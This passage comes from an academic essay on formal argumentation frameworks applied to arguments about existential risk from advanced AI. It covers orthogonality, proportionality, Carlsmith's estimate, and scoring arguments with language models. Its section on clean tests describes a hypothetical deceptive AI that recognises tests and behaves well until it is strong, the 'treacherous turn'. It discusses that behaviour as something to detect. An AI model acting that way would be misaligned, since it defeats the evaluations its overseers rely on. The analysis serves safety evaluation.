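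If the modeller writes the inference as a defeasible rule, m: Sing, Orth ⇒ Risk, the objection becomes TwoSenses ⇒ ¬m, which undercuts the inference. A reasoner then accepts Sing and Orth but neither Risk nor ¬Risk. This fits the paper's conclusion that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk, and its caveat that the argument might still turn out to be sound. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* also maps the objection as an undercut.

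If the modeller writes Sing, Orth → Risk instead, there is no rule name for the objection to deny, and the critic has to attack a premise. Müller and Cannon supply the material for this, because they also ask what happens if both premises use one sense:

- In the general sense, they reject Orth. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a system that greatly exceeds humans in every domain should be able to do so too.
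- In the instrumental sense, they doubt Sing. A chess program is superhuman at chess but knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous it would have to step outside the game and consider, for instance, its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. A system that can widen its view this far seems to have general intelligence, and they see no reason why it would stop short of reflecting on its goals.

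Changing the rule from strict to defeasible lets the critic undercut the inference. An undercutter succeeds whatever its strength, but an attack on Orth fails if the defender ranks Orth above the attacking argument. The strict rule also doesn't allow for exceptions. Even if intelligence is compatible with any goal, developers might reliably choose safe ones, so the premises could be true without much risk. The defeasible rule is the better encoding because it allows both this objection and the one about two senses.

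Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goals, but thinks it would rarely change them. If a system with the goal of maximising paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead, it needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Its current standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should normally keep its goal. One exception is that a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the system changed its goal, and offer to make a huge number of them if it did. The system would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

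He also answers the objection that the limits on which thoughts such a system can reach are arbitrary. He replies that the system can consider the claim that killing all humans would have negative utility. But if "utility" means progress towards the system's own goal, the claim may be false, and a highly intelligent system would reject it because it is false.

In the defeasible encoding, this reply is an argument for ¬TwoSenses. The reply and the argument for TwoSenses rebut each other, so the outcome depends on their relative strength. If the reply is stronger, m applies again and Risk is acceptable. If the two are equally strong, Risk is undecided. In the strict encoding, the reply defends Sing in the instrumental sense, since a system with a wide view of the world may use that whole view to pursue one goal.

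The reply works well for a system whose final goal is fixed by stipulation. Häggström admits that it would mostly fail if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He also concedes some circularity, since his reply assumes that stable final goals are possible, which those three claims together would rule out. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, and argues that some existential risk remains because their joint probability is below one. ASPIC+ has no good way to record this, because the reply fails completely if the modeller enters the three claims as an accepted undercutter, and the concession is lost if the modeller omits them.

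### Clean tests and deceptive systems

People often argue that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests, and a common objection is that a deceptive model would have behaved well too. ASPIC+ can represent the argument as a rule scheme, t(x): Clean(x) ⇒ Safe(x), where x stands for any system, and the objection as an argument for ¬t(x), meaning that the rule does not apply to x. Because each system has its own instance of the rule, a reason to suspect one model of deception does not block the inference that a simple spam filter is safe.

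A user's report that the model gave dangerous advice would be a rebuttal, because it supports ¬Safe. If the laboratory has run only fifty tests, the report may defeat the argument for safety. If the laboratory then runs fifty thousand, all clean, it can replace t with a stronger rule based on the larger sample, and the rebuttal fails because the user may well have been mistaken. More tests of the same kind do not help against the undercutting objection, which applies to the new rule for the same reason as to the old one.

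Suppose that before testing there is a 90% chance that a model is safe, a 9% chance that it has an ordinary fault that appears in 1% of test conversations, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive and always behaves well in tests. After a thousand clean conversations, the chance of an ordinary fault is below 0.001%. The chance of deception has risen slightly, to 1.1%, because the tests almost ruled out an ordinary fault but could not detect deception.

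The calculation also counts against the encoding, because the undercutter removes the argument entirely even though the tests raised the chance that the model is safe from 90% to almost 99%. Splitting the conclusion works better. Clean tests support the claim that the model has no ordinary fault, and that claim, combined with a separate claim that the model is not deceptive, supports Safe. The objection then blocks only an inference from clean tests to the absence of deception.

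There must also be some reason to think that an undercutter applies to the case at hand. In an example that Pandžić takes from Pollock, someone sees a table that looks red and then learns that the room has red lighting, which undercuts the inference that the table is red. The observer has to learn that the light is red, because merely knowing that red light would make a white table look red does not stop anyone from trusting their eyes. Likewise, the fact that a deceptive system would pass the tests undercuts them only if there is some reason to think that this system could be deceptive, such as signs that it can recognise a test.

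Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, explores what happens when people use such an objection too freely. Some people argue that pointless suffering is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so our failure to find a reason for some suffering does not show that there is none. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar move with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its real aims once it is strong enough to succeed. Good behaviour is then no evidence of good aims. In an account of the paper for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher claims that both moves have significant epistemic drawbacks. These could be that a theist who cannot judge God's reasons may be unable to rule out that God has good reasons to mislead people,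 and that someone who dismisses all good behaviour may have no way left to learn that a system is safe.

Defenders of the undercutter can reply that it has a much narrower scope. It concerns only systems that are able to plan around their tests, and people can inspect, copy and retrain such systems, which no theist can do with God. This reply is good only if some result of the inspection would count against deception. The undercutter depends on three claims, and each of them is open to evidence:

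- *The system may have aims that it would hide.* Researchers could examine its internal computations for signs of such aims, with methods that they had already tried on systems whose aims they knew.
- *It can tell tests from real use.* Evaluators could build tests out of real requests, so that there is nothing to recognise.
- *It would behave well throughout the tests.* A laboratory could deliberately train copies to pursue hidden aims and see whether the tests catch them.

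Each kind of evidence has its own undercutters. Copies trained to deceive may be clumsier than a system that learned to deceive unprompted. Asking a model whether it recognises tests is itself a behavioural test, and a deceptive model could feign ignorance. Evidence the system cannot shape, or does not know anyone is collecting, is therefore more useful than further conversations with it.

Ordinary tests regain some value if deception is imperfect. If a deceptive system reveals itself in one of every thousand test conversations, then a thousand clean conversations reduce the odds of deception to about 37% of what they were, and ten thousand make deception very unlikely. So the objection that tests are worthless against deception depends on the strong premise that the system almost never reveals itself. Someone who will accept no evidence against that premise or the other two is in the position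 Danaher describes, unlike someone who can say which results would change their mind.

### Keeping accepted conclusions consistent

Once arguments have internal structure, an extension can be free of attacks and still contain contradictory conclusions. Caminada and Amgoud, in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, proposed rationality postulates to exclude such results. For every extension, the set of conclusions should satisfy these conditions:

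- **Closure:** if the set contains all the conditions of a strict rule, it also contains the rule's conclusion.
- **Direct consistency:** the set does not contain both a sentence and its negation.
- **Indirect consistency:** no contradiction appears when one adds everything that follows from the set by strict rules.

Suppose a model passed its evaluations, which supports open deployment, but someone has discovered a capability that the developer did not disclose, which supports isolating the model. Open deployment means external access, and isolation means none:

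- o: Passed ⇒ Open
- i: Undisclosed ⇒ Isolate
- Open → Access
- Isolate → ¬Access

The arguments for Access and ¬Access both end in strict rules, so neither can rebut the other. No argument denies Open or Isolate. There are therefore no attacks, and the only extension contains all four conclusions, including both Access and ¬Access. Closure holds, but both consistency postulates fail. A laboratory that followed this record would have to both give outsiders access to the model and deny it.

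The remedy is to close the strict rules under transposition by adding their contrapositives, ¬Access → ¬Open and Access → ¬Isolate. The argument for isolation then extends to ¬Open, which rebuts the argument for deployment. The argument for deployment likewise extends to ¬Isolate, which rebuts the argument for isolation. Under the last-link principle, if rule i ranks above rule o, the only extension contains Isolate, ¬Access and ¬Open. If the rules are equally strong, there are two preferred extensions, one for each policy, and the grounded extension contains only the two facts.

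If both policies require monitoring, each preferred extension contains an argument for monitoring, though a different one. Prakken gives two definitions of a justified conclusion. The first requires a single argument for the conclusion that belongs to every extension, so monitoring is not justified. The second requires only that every extension contain some argument for the conclusion, so monitoring is justified. A laboratory that has to act under either policy should use the second definition.

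Prakken reports a theorem that ASPIC+ satisfies both consistency postulates under three conditions, while closure needs no conditions. First, the strict rules must be closed under transposition, or under contraposition, a similar property that classical logic has. Second, the axioms must not imply a contradiction under the strict rules. Third, the preference ordering must be reasonable, which means, among other things, that arguments with no fallible parts rank above all others and that only fallible parts affect an argument's strength. Last link and weakest link are both reasonable. A program can add the transposed rules automatically, and for a finite list of rules like this one it can also check whether the axioms meet the second condition.

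If Access and ¬Access attack each other directly and no rules are added, each preferred extension contains Open, Isolate and one of the two claims about access. This satisfies direct consistency, but closure and indirect consistency fail because the laboratory still accepts two policies that cannot both be carried out. *Senses of ‘argument’ in instantiated argumentation frameworks* criticises the original ASPIC for satisfying the postulates only if the modeller first chooses a suitable combination, such as restricted rebuttal with preferred extensions or unrestricted rebuttal with the grounded extension.

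Li and Parsons, in *On argumentation with purely defeasible rules*, avoid that choice by turning every strict rule into a defeasible one and every axiom into an ordinary premise. Their system allows unrestricted rebuttal and satisfies the postulates under all of Dung's standard definitions, but closure and indirect consistency add almost nothing when there are no strict rules. Converting the four original deployment rules this way, without their transpositions, means a reasoner can again accept both Open and Isolate. The postulates rule out only conflicts recorded in the strict rules, so ASPIC+ will also accept open deployment and isolation together if nobody has written down that they exclude each other.

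Too many strict rules also cause trouble. Suppose the modeller includes every inference of classical logic, and two forecasters disagree about whether there will be AI+ by 2040. An argument can combine their two conclusions and derive any sentence, for instance that the laboratory's fire alarm is broken. This argument may defeat a good argument that the alarm works. Since the forecasters' arguments defeat each other, neither is in the grounded extension, and nothing in that extension defends the argument that the alarm works. Contradictions made classical records useless in the same way. Grooters and Prakken's variant, ASPIC⋆, prevents this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of sentences and never applying one strict rule directly to the result of another.

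Structure also helps distinguish between kinds of self-attacking arguments, which is not possible in Dung's theory. The combined argument about the fire alarm draws on two contradictory conclusions, and a reasoner should reject it outright. Prakken contrasts it with a witness, John, who says that he is not credible. Like the expert who says that nobody should trust experts, John casts doubt on everything he says. Prakken thinks this doubt should stand, because a court should not rely on a witness who calls himself unreliable to establish that the suspect stabbed the victim.

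## Support between arguments and degrees of strength

Dung's frameworks cannot record that P, the proportionality thesis, is also a reason for A, because they have no support relation. Without support, they leave out most of what people write when they argue. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, used a program to map a risk assessment report and found about one attack for every twelve supports. Even the first 2008 presidential debate between Barack Obama and John McCain had only about one attack for every four supports.

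A bipolar argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, the attacks between them and the supports between them. However, "X supports Y" is ambiguous. It can mean that X is enough to establish Y, that Y cannot be accepted without X, or that X is some evidence for Y.

### Three readings of a support arrow

*Collective Argumentation* distinguishes three kinds of support:

- Deductive support: anyone who accepts X must also accept Y.
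- Necessary support: anyone who accepts Y must also accept X.
- Evidential support: some arguments are prima facie, which means that they need no support. Any other argument is acceptable only if a chain of supports leads to it from prima facie arguments.

The first two are converses of each other, since X deductively supports Y exactly when Y necessarily supports X. *On the Semantics of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) describes how to translate either into a plain Dung framework by replacing the supports with extra attacks. The table shows which attacks the translation adds when X supports Y.

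| Reading | Attack in the record | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | Y attacks Z | X attacks Z (supported attack) |
| Deductive | Z attacks Y | Z attacks X (mediated attack) |
| Necessary | Z attacks X | Z attacks Y (secondary attack) |
| Necessary | X attacks Z | Y attacks Z |

Under evidential support, an attack counts only if the attacker also has a chain of support. A reasoner can therefore defend an argument either by defeating its attackers or by cutting off their support, as *Abstract argumentation and answer set programming* (2022) explains. If X supports Y, an attack on X threatens Y only when Y has no other chain of support.

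Let N be the argument that AI+ could run in many copies, providing a large workforce to design its successor. Suppose P and N both support A, and C attacks P. Every argument except A is prima facie, and D is not in the record yet.

| Reading | A, if only P supports it | A, if P and N support it |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | in | in |
| Necessary | out | out |
| Evidential | not accepted | in |

On the deductive reading, C's attack on P does not affect A, which stays in even after losing its only reason. On the necessary reading, C's attack on P becomes an attack on A, and N cannot make up for the loss of P. Only the evidential reading gives the result most people would expect in both columns.

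The deductive reading also has an odd effect in the other direction. Suppose someone adds E, the argument that today's feedback loops are too weak, as an attack on A. E then also makes a mediated attack on P and N, so a reasoner who accepts E must reject the claim that AI+ could run in many copies. That would be correct if copying guaranteed AI++, but copying is only a reason to expect AI++. Deductive support therefore suits strict rules better than defeasible ones.

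According to *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), researchers intended bipolar frameworks for studying different types of support, and there is no "absolute" way to choose which indirect attacks to include. Whoever draws an argument map has to specify how to interpret its arrows before a program can compute anything from them.

### Premises that work only together

P and N are independent reasons because each gives some support to A without the other. Müller and Cannon's premises, Sing and Orth, support the conclusion Risk only when taken together. A superintelligent system that was certain to have good goals would pose little risk, and so would a system with terrible goals that had no chance of existing.

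If Sing and Orth each have a separate arrow to Risk, the evidential reading wrongly keeps Risk when Orth falls. The necessary reading correctly removes Risk, but it also wrongly removes A when P falls and N still stands. A map with both joint and independent reasons therefore needs more than one kind of arrow. Evidence-based frameworks provide this by letting a set of arguments support another argument, so {Sing, Orth} supports Risk, while {P} and {N} each support A.

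*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Bipolar Argumentation* (2019) describes bipolar ABA, a restricted form of assumption-based argumentation in which every rule has exactly one assumption as its condition, so joint premises cannot be represented directly. This is a serious limit for risk analysis, because many accidents happen only when several things fail at once.

Abstract dialectical frameworks, which Gerhard Brewka and Stefan Woltran introduced in 2010, avoid fixed meanings for arrows. Each node has its own acceptance condition, a formula that states which combinations of the nodes linked to it make it acceptable. For the two examples, the conditions could be:

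- A: (P ∨ N) ∧ ¬D
- D: ¬P
- P: ¬C
- C: ⊤ (always acceptable)
- Risk: Sing ∧ Orth ∧ ¬TwoSenses

C is acceptable, so P is not. D is therefore acceptable and A is not, in spite of N. If someone shows that C is wrong and changes its condition to one that is never true, P becomes acceptable, D becomes unacceptable, and A is acceptable again. A condition can also require, for example, that at least two of three supporters be acceptable. The drawback is that anyone who adds an objection to A must also rewrite A's condition, whereas in Dung's theory they only add an argument and an arrow.

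Even a correct arrow in an argument map can leave out much of the reasoning. *Understanding Enthymemes in Argument Maps* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2024) gives an example in which the argument that cars pollute and so harm health supports the claim that cities should ban cars. That claim has no stated premises, so it is unclear what the argument supports. Presumably it supports an unstated premise, such as that cities should ban whatever harms health. Three of the five arguments in the map are claims without premises.

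Ben-Naim and colleagues use classical logic to represent what the text states and defaults to represent what it leaves out. One set of defaults leads from an argument's premises to its claim, and another leads from the claim to the arguments it supports or attacks. For example, the arrow from N to A might contain the default that if AI+ can run in many copies, and nothing stops them from dividing up the work, design will speed up. Someone who expects a shortage of computing power can object to this default while granting that copying is possible. A program can also check whether a claim follows from its premises and whether a link labelled as support is correctly labelled. Ben-Naim and colleagues leave algorithms for finding the missing defaults to future work, so for now someone has to supply them.

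### Base scores and two update rules

A quantitative bipolar framework gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength. It combines the final strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one quantity and uses that to adjust the base score.

Let v₀ be an argument's base score, a₁, …, aₙ the final strengths of its attackers, and s₁, …, sₘ those of its supporters. DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", first combines each side:

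- v_a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers
- v_s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ), or 0 if there are no supporters

The final strength σ is then

- σ = v₀ − v₀(v_a − v_s) if v_a is at least v_s
- σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v_s − v_a) if v_s is greater

The quadratic energy model adds the strengths instead of multiplying:

- E = (s₁ + … + sₘ) − (a₁ + … + aₙ), and h = E² / (1 + E²)
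- σ = v₀ − v₀h if E is zero or negative
- σ = v₀ + (1 − v₀)h if E is positive

In this formula, E stands for the energy, not the argument about feedback loops. The next table applies both rules to the original chain, in which C attacks P, P attacks D and D attacks A. All base scores are 0.5.

| Arguments in the record | A under DF-QuAD | A under quadratic energy | A in Dung's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
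| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | in |
| A, D | 0.25 | 0.4 | out |
| A, D, P | 0.375 | about 0.431 | in |
| A, D, P, C | 0.3125 | about 0.422 | out |

For the last row, C has no attackers and keeps its 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, P falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, D to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and A to 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125. Under quadratic energy, an argument with a single attacker of strength a has a final strength of v₀/(1 + a²), which gives 0.4 for P, about 0.431 for D and about 0.422 for A.

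In Dung's theory, A's label flips with every new argument, but here the changes get smaller as the new argument gets further from A, so it matters less who argues last. P also restores only part of what A lost to D. Someone who thinks D is well supported and P is weak can give them base scores of 0.8 and 0.3. If A's base score is still 0.5, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.1 after D is added and 0.22 after P is added. This is much closer to how a careful reader would react than full reinstatement.

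*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) also uses weights on the arrows. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies the strength of the attacker or supporter, so an argument's relevance can be represented separately from its soundness. If D is true but largely irrelevant to A, the modeller can give its attack a low weight instead of deleting it. With a weight of 0.2, D stays at 0.375 and A rises from 0.3125 to about 0.46.

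The two rules differ most when an argument is certain. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 1 reduces its target to 0, whatever the target's base score. Adding a second attacker and one supporter, each of strength 1, returns the target to its full base score, because the combined attack v_a and combined support v_s are both 1 and cancel. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) calls such results counterintuitive. Quadratic energy halves the target's score in both cases, since two attackers and one supporter still leave a net attack of 1. But if the attacker is a proven refutation, halving the score is also strange, and DF-QuAD's zero is clearly better.

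If P and C attack each other, a program can repeat the updates until the scores settle. All four arguments settle at one third under DF-QuAD and at about 0.424 under quadratic energy. The grounded labelling leaves all four undecided, but a reader who saw only the scores wouldn't know that the dispute between P and C was unresolved.

### Counting an objection twice

Chalmers says that each gain in intelligence may bring a smaller gain in design ability. Thorstad says that good ideas become harder to find. Suppose a modeller enters these as two separate arguments, D and D′, which both attack A. Each has a base score of 0.5 and is attacked by P. With C in the record, adding D′ lowers A from 0.3125 to about 0.195 under DF-QuAD, and from about 0.422 to about 0.287 under quadratic energy, even though this second version of the objection adds no new information. In Dung's theory, adding D′ changes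 nothing, because D and D′ have the same attacker and so get the same label.

The error arises because DF-QuAD computes v_a with the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, and two wordings of the same objection are not independent. The error also lets anyone who dislikes A lower its score simply by paraphrasing D.

Merging the duplicates would help. Ben-Naim and colleagues suggest that a text classifier could assign the same logical atom to two premises such as that government printing of money can raise prices and that quantitative easing can cause inflation. This works when two sentences make the same point, but partial overlap is harder to handle. Thorstad's drug and semiconductor figures come from different industries, so they are not duplicates, but a common cause such as rising research costs could affect both. Entering them separately at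 full strength would then overstate the case against A, while merging them would discard some evidence.

An argument can also be counted twice within one graph. If P supports A as well as attacking D, as Chalmers intended, DF-QuAD gives A a strength of 0.625 instead of 0.375 when D and P are in the record, and 0.4375 when C is added. Whether A ends above or below 0.5 now depends on C, but without the support arrow A was below 0.5 in both cases. P's weak evidence, the comparison between Turing and an average person, affects A through both the attack on D and the direct support, and the formula treats these as separate considerations.

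### What the scores mean

If a graph contains only attacks, has no cycles, and has at most one path from any argument to another, DF-QuAD's final strengths can be interpreted exactly as probabilities. Suppose that each argument has an independent probability, equal to its base score, of being sound on its own, and that a sound argument stands unless an argument that stands attacks it. An argument's final strength is then the probability that it stands. The 0.3125 is therefore the probability that the argument for AI++ stands, which is different from the probability that there will be AI++, because AI++ could arrive for a reason that the graph doesn't include.

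This interpretation no longer works once an argument has both attackers and supporters, because the difference between v_s and v_a does not correspond to the probability of any such event. Quadratic energy doesn't produce probabilities even in simple cases. If two claims that cannot both be true attack each other, and each has a base score of 0.9, both settle at about 0.64. These strengths add up to 1.28, but the probabilities of two incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1.

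If the scores instead measure how convincing an argument is, then 0.31 under one rule and 0.42 under the other are compatible, because the rules use different scales. But it is then unclear why anyone should accept a claim at 0.51 and reject it at 0.49, or how a laboratory should weigh a score of 0.31 against the drawbacks of a delay, because those decisions require probabilities.

### Carlsmith's five per cent

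Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigned probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% to the six steps that appeared earlier as a chain of defaults. The first 40% is for the claim that aligned agents will be much harder to build, and the second is for the disempowerment of humanity. The product of all six is about 5%.

He described the estimate as highly unstable and hoped mainly that setting out the argument would make debate more productive. In a May 2022 note, he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes to individual probabilities can have that effect when many are multiplied together. For example, raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would take the total from 5% to 10%.

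A system that can only accept or reject claims hides differences in probability that matter for decisions. If "AI will cause an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070" has a probability of 5%, a reasonable person would reject it, and the system would give it the same label as a claim with a probability of one in a billion. Yet no regulator would license a reactor with a 5% chance of a meltdown, even though a meltdown would be unlikely.

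A defender of these systems can reply that the record contains the wrong claim. Carlsmith's argument supports the claim that the risk is not negligible, for instance that it is at least 1%. In ASPIC+, each premise would then be a lower limit, such as "step 3 has a probability of at least 40%", and a strict rule would multiply the limits. A program can check the arithmetic, and critics can attack any of the six premises. I think this reply succeeds, but the modeller must choose the strength of each premise carefully. If a critic shows that step 3 has a probability of only 20%, the premise "at least 40%" is defeated and so is the argument, even though the product would still be about 2.6%. With the other figures unchanged, 8% for step 3 is enough to keep the product above 1%, so the modeller should enter "at least 8%" instead.

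With this reply, someone must also decide what counts as negligible, and that depends on the action being considered. A 1% risk might justify a research programme but not a worldwide ban on large models. The record may therefore need several claims with different thresholds, each with its own premises.

The obvious way to encode Carlsmith's argument in a quantitative bipolar framework gives a badly wrong result, even though these frameworks already use numbers. If the six premises separately support the conclusion, with his percentages as their base scores, and the conclusion has a base score of 0, DF-QuAD gives the conclusion a strength of about 0.9996, whereas Carlsmith's estimate is 5%. If the premises instead form a chain, with each supporting the next, the last premise gets the same score. Both encodings treat joint premises as independent reasons. Support can only raise a score in these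 frameworks, whereas each extra condition in a joint argument lowers the probability of the conclusion.

Multiplication has its own bias, because the result depends on which outcome the author breaks into steps. Someone who listed six conditions for a good future and gave each a conditional probability of 80% would get a 26% chance of reaching it by that route. Both products could be correct, since each covers only one route.

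### Base scores from language models

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to supply both the arguments and their scores. The model writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven arguments including the claim. In response to a second prompt, the model rates its confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each argument makes a compelling case, and these ratings become the arguments' base scores. The claim's base score is either 0.5 or the model's own estimate. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if that strength is above 0.5.

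Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims about common misconceptions, questions that need several steps of reasoning, and medicine. The argumentative versions were roughly as accurate as the same models answering directly or reasoning step by step first. With GPT-4o mini, the best argumentative version scored 81% on misconceptions, against 78% for direct answers, but 71% on medicine, against 74%. In an additional test on medicine with the larger GPT-4o, the scores were 83%, against 85%.

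The main benefit is that a user can see how the system reached its verdict and dispute it. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a claim because it gave a fallacious counterargument a score of 0.9. When a user lowered this to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under DF-QuAD, raising an argument's base score cannot lower the claim's strength if the path between them contains an even number of attacks, and cannot raise it if the number is odd. In the amplification chain, P is two attacks away from A and C is three, so a higher score for P cannot weaken A and a higher score for C cannot strengthen it. This property is useful for checking the calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model assigned the counterargument 0.9.

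*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl et al., 2025) compared four ways of getting the scores. One asked the model directly, and the other three sampled several answers and measured how much they varied in meaning or contradicted each other. Asking directly gave the best accuracy in 25 of 36 configurations and was never significantly worse than the best method, though the models were small and each experiment ran only once. Consistency might also be a poor measure here because a model can repeat the same bad argument across samples.

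Han and colleagues found much weaker results in a test on 2,186 questions about the outcomes of debates, court cases and online discussions. The argumentative system scored about 66% with one layer of arguments and 65% with two, while the same language model scored 74% when answering directly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the argumentative system, which used a neutral starting score of 0.5 for the claim, a setting that had also done worse in the earlier experiments. But it shows that generating and scoring arguments does not reliably improve a judgement.

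Han and colleagues' own method reached 78%. It generates arguments from the perspective of each speaker in the debate, scores arguments and arrows separately, and takes the claim's starting probability from a second model built to choose between given answers. That model scored 77% by itself, so the arguments added little more than one percentage point. The arguments helped most when that model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The formula seems to contribute something, because a language model that was given the same graph and scores and chose the answer directly reached only 75%.

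Replacing the second model's estimate with 0.5 lowered the accuracy of Han and colleagues' method from 78% to about 75%. In a dispute like the one over amplification, however, an estimated starting score can count arguments twice. A model that has read Chalmers, Thorstad and their critics will probably take D and P into account when it scores A, and adding D and P to the graph counts them again. Starting A at 0.5 avoids this, but the result then depends entirely on the arguments entered and their scores.

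These tests also used questions with known answers. Nobody can yet check a model's scores for P or D in this way, and good accuracy on medical claims is only weak evidence that a model can judge forecasts about AI+. Many of the debate questions were about who persuaded an audience or a judge rather than who was right.

Cakar and Kristensson's risk assessment system uses bipolar ABA without base scores, so a claim either belongs to an acceptable set or does not. A coordinating agent leads a panel of typically five to eight expert agents through the Structured What-If Technique, an industrial method for identifying hazards. Each expert combines an agent that proposes ideas with one that criticises them, and the panel writes a shared report. A language model then extracts the individual claims, and a smaller model builds the graph by classifying pairs of claims as support, attack or neither.

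Users can add a list of facts, and the program flags any claim in the graph that a fact attacks. In a demonstration, it found contradictions that Cakar and Kristensson had planted by adding facts chosen to conflict with particular statements in the report. They did not report how often it misses a contradiction or raises a false alarm. They also note that attacks can spread very far in graphs with many supports. This is expected in bipolar ABA, where support is deductive and an attack on a conclusion counts against everything that leads to it.

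Classifying pairs is the least reliable part. On a collection of short argumentative texts, the smaller model had an F1 score of 0.79, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true relations it finds. When it labelled a pair as an attack, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 70% of the attacks. In an accept-or-reject system, a single missed attack can make a bad argument acceptable.

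## Burden of proof and standards of acceptance

When the proportionality thesis (P) and the complexity brake (C) are equally strong, P loses under defeasible logic, while the grounded labelling leaves all four arguments in the amplification example undecided. A forecaster can leave an argument undecided, but a regulator must either allow or forbid the release of an AI system. Courts have the same problem and solve it with a burden of proof, a rule that one side must prove a claim or lose.

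Disputes about AI risk often depend on who bears the burden of proof. One side asks for proof that advanced AI is dangerous, the other asks for proof that it is safe, and neither may have the proof the other wants.

### Ordinary premises, assumptions and exceptions

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) builds burdens of proof into a formal system called Carneades. Each argument in Carneades is either pro or con a statement, and each of its premises has one of three types. The table applies these types to a laboratory's argument that its model is honest because a thousand test conversations showed no deception.

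| Type | Example | Who must produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | The tests found no deception | The laboratory, from the start |
| Assumption | The grading software read every conversation | The laboratory, once someone questions it |
| Exception | The model can tell a test from real use | The critic |

Gordon and colleagues' program also records whether anyone has questioned a statement and whether a decision-maker has accepted or rejected it. Once there is a decision, the program uses it instead of evaluating the arguments.

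The premise types also determine which questions a defender must answer. Some counterarguments on the AI Impacts list, for example, are only claims that something is unclear. If the unclear point is an assumption, such an objection blocks the argument until a defender supports the point. If the objection amounts to claiming an exception, it has no effect without evidence.

Carneades doesn't allow cycles, so P and C cannot attack each other directly. They become arguments for and against the same statement, Prop. Every statement is then either acceptable or not, depending on its proof standard.

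### Four proof standards

The 2007 version had three standards, the strictest of which requires an argument for the claim and no usable argument against it. Gordon and Walton's *A Formal Model of Legal Proofs Standard and Burdens* later defined four standards modelled on the law. An audience, such as a judge or a regulator, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. An argument is applicable if its premises hold and none of its exceptions do. In the table, *p* is the weight of the strongest applicable argument for the claim and *c* is the weight of the strongest against it, or 0 if there is none.

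| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one applicable argument for the claim |
| Preponderance of the evidence | *p* > *c* |
| Clear and convincing evidence | *p* > *c*, *p* > α and *p* − *c* > β |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The same, and *c* < γ |

Gordon and Walton leave the thresholds α, β and γ to the rules of each proceeding. They reject attempts to turn the standards into probabilities, such as 0.51 for preponderance.

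They compare only the strongest arguments because they don't think anyone can assume that arguments are independent. Restating D, the argument from diminishing returns, therefore has no effect, whereas under DF-QuAD it lowered A's score. But independent confirmation has no effect either. Five independent studies that each have a weight of 0.5 still lose to one argument with a weight of 0.6, unless the modeller combines them into a single argument and the audience gives it a higher weight.

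In the amplification example, whether AI++ is acceptable depends on the proof standard for Prop. Let Blocked be an exception to A, let D be an argument for Blocked, and let Prop be an exception to D. Suppose P and C each weigh 0.5. Under the scintilla standard, P is enough to make Prop acceptable, so D is not applicable and AI++ is acceptable. Under preponderance, Prop is not acceptable, so D is applicable, Blocked is acceptable, and A is not applicable.

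Gordon and colleagues defend such results by arguing that choosing a standard is a policy decision. Whoever argued for Prop had to prove it and failed, so it is reasonable to continue without it. This defence works well for a court, which has to reach a verdict, but it is less convincing for a forecast. A tie over Prop is a reason to be unsure about AI++, and a rule that resolves the tie in D's favour adds no evidence that returns diminish.

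### The same evidence with different burdens

Suppose a regulator is considering the claim "this system poses unacceptable risk". The best argument for it weighs 0.6 and the best argument against it weighs 0.5. To meet the regulator's standard of clear and convincing evidence, the argument for the claim must weigh more than 0.5 and outweigh the argument against it by more than 0.3.

| Standard | "Unacceptable risk" | Its denial |
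|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | acceptable | acceptable |
| Preponderance of the evidence | acceptable | not acceptable |
| Clear and convincing evidence | not acceptable | not acceptable |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | not acceptable | not acceptable |

Under the clear and convincing standard, the claim fails because its margin is only 0.1, and the denial fails because it has the weaker argument. The outcome therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. The developer may release the system if a critic must prove unacceptable risk before the regulator can stop a release, but not if the developer must prove that the risk is acceptable. The critic could meet the standard with an argument weighing more than 0.8, and the developer with one weighing more than 0.9. Each could also try to weaken the other's argument.

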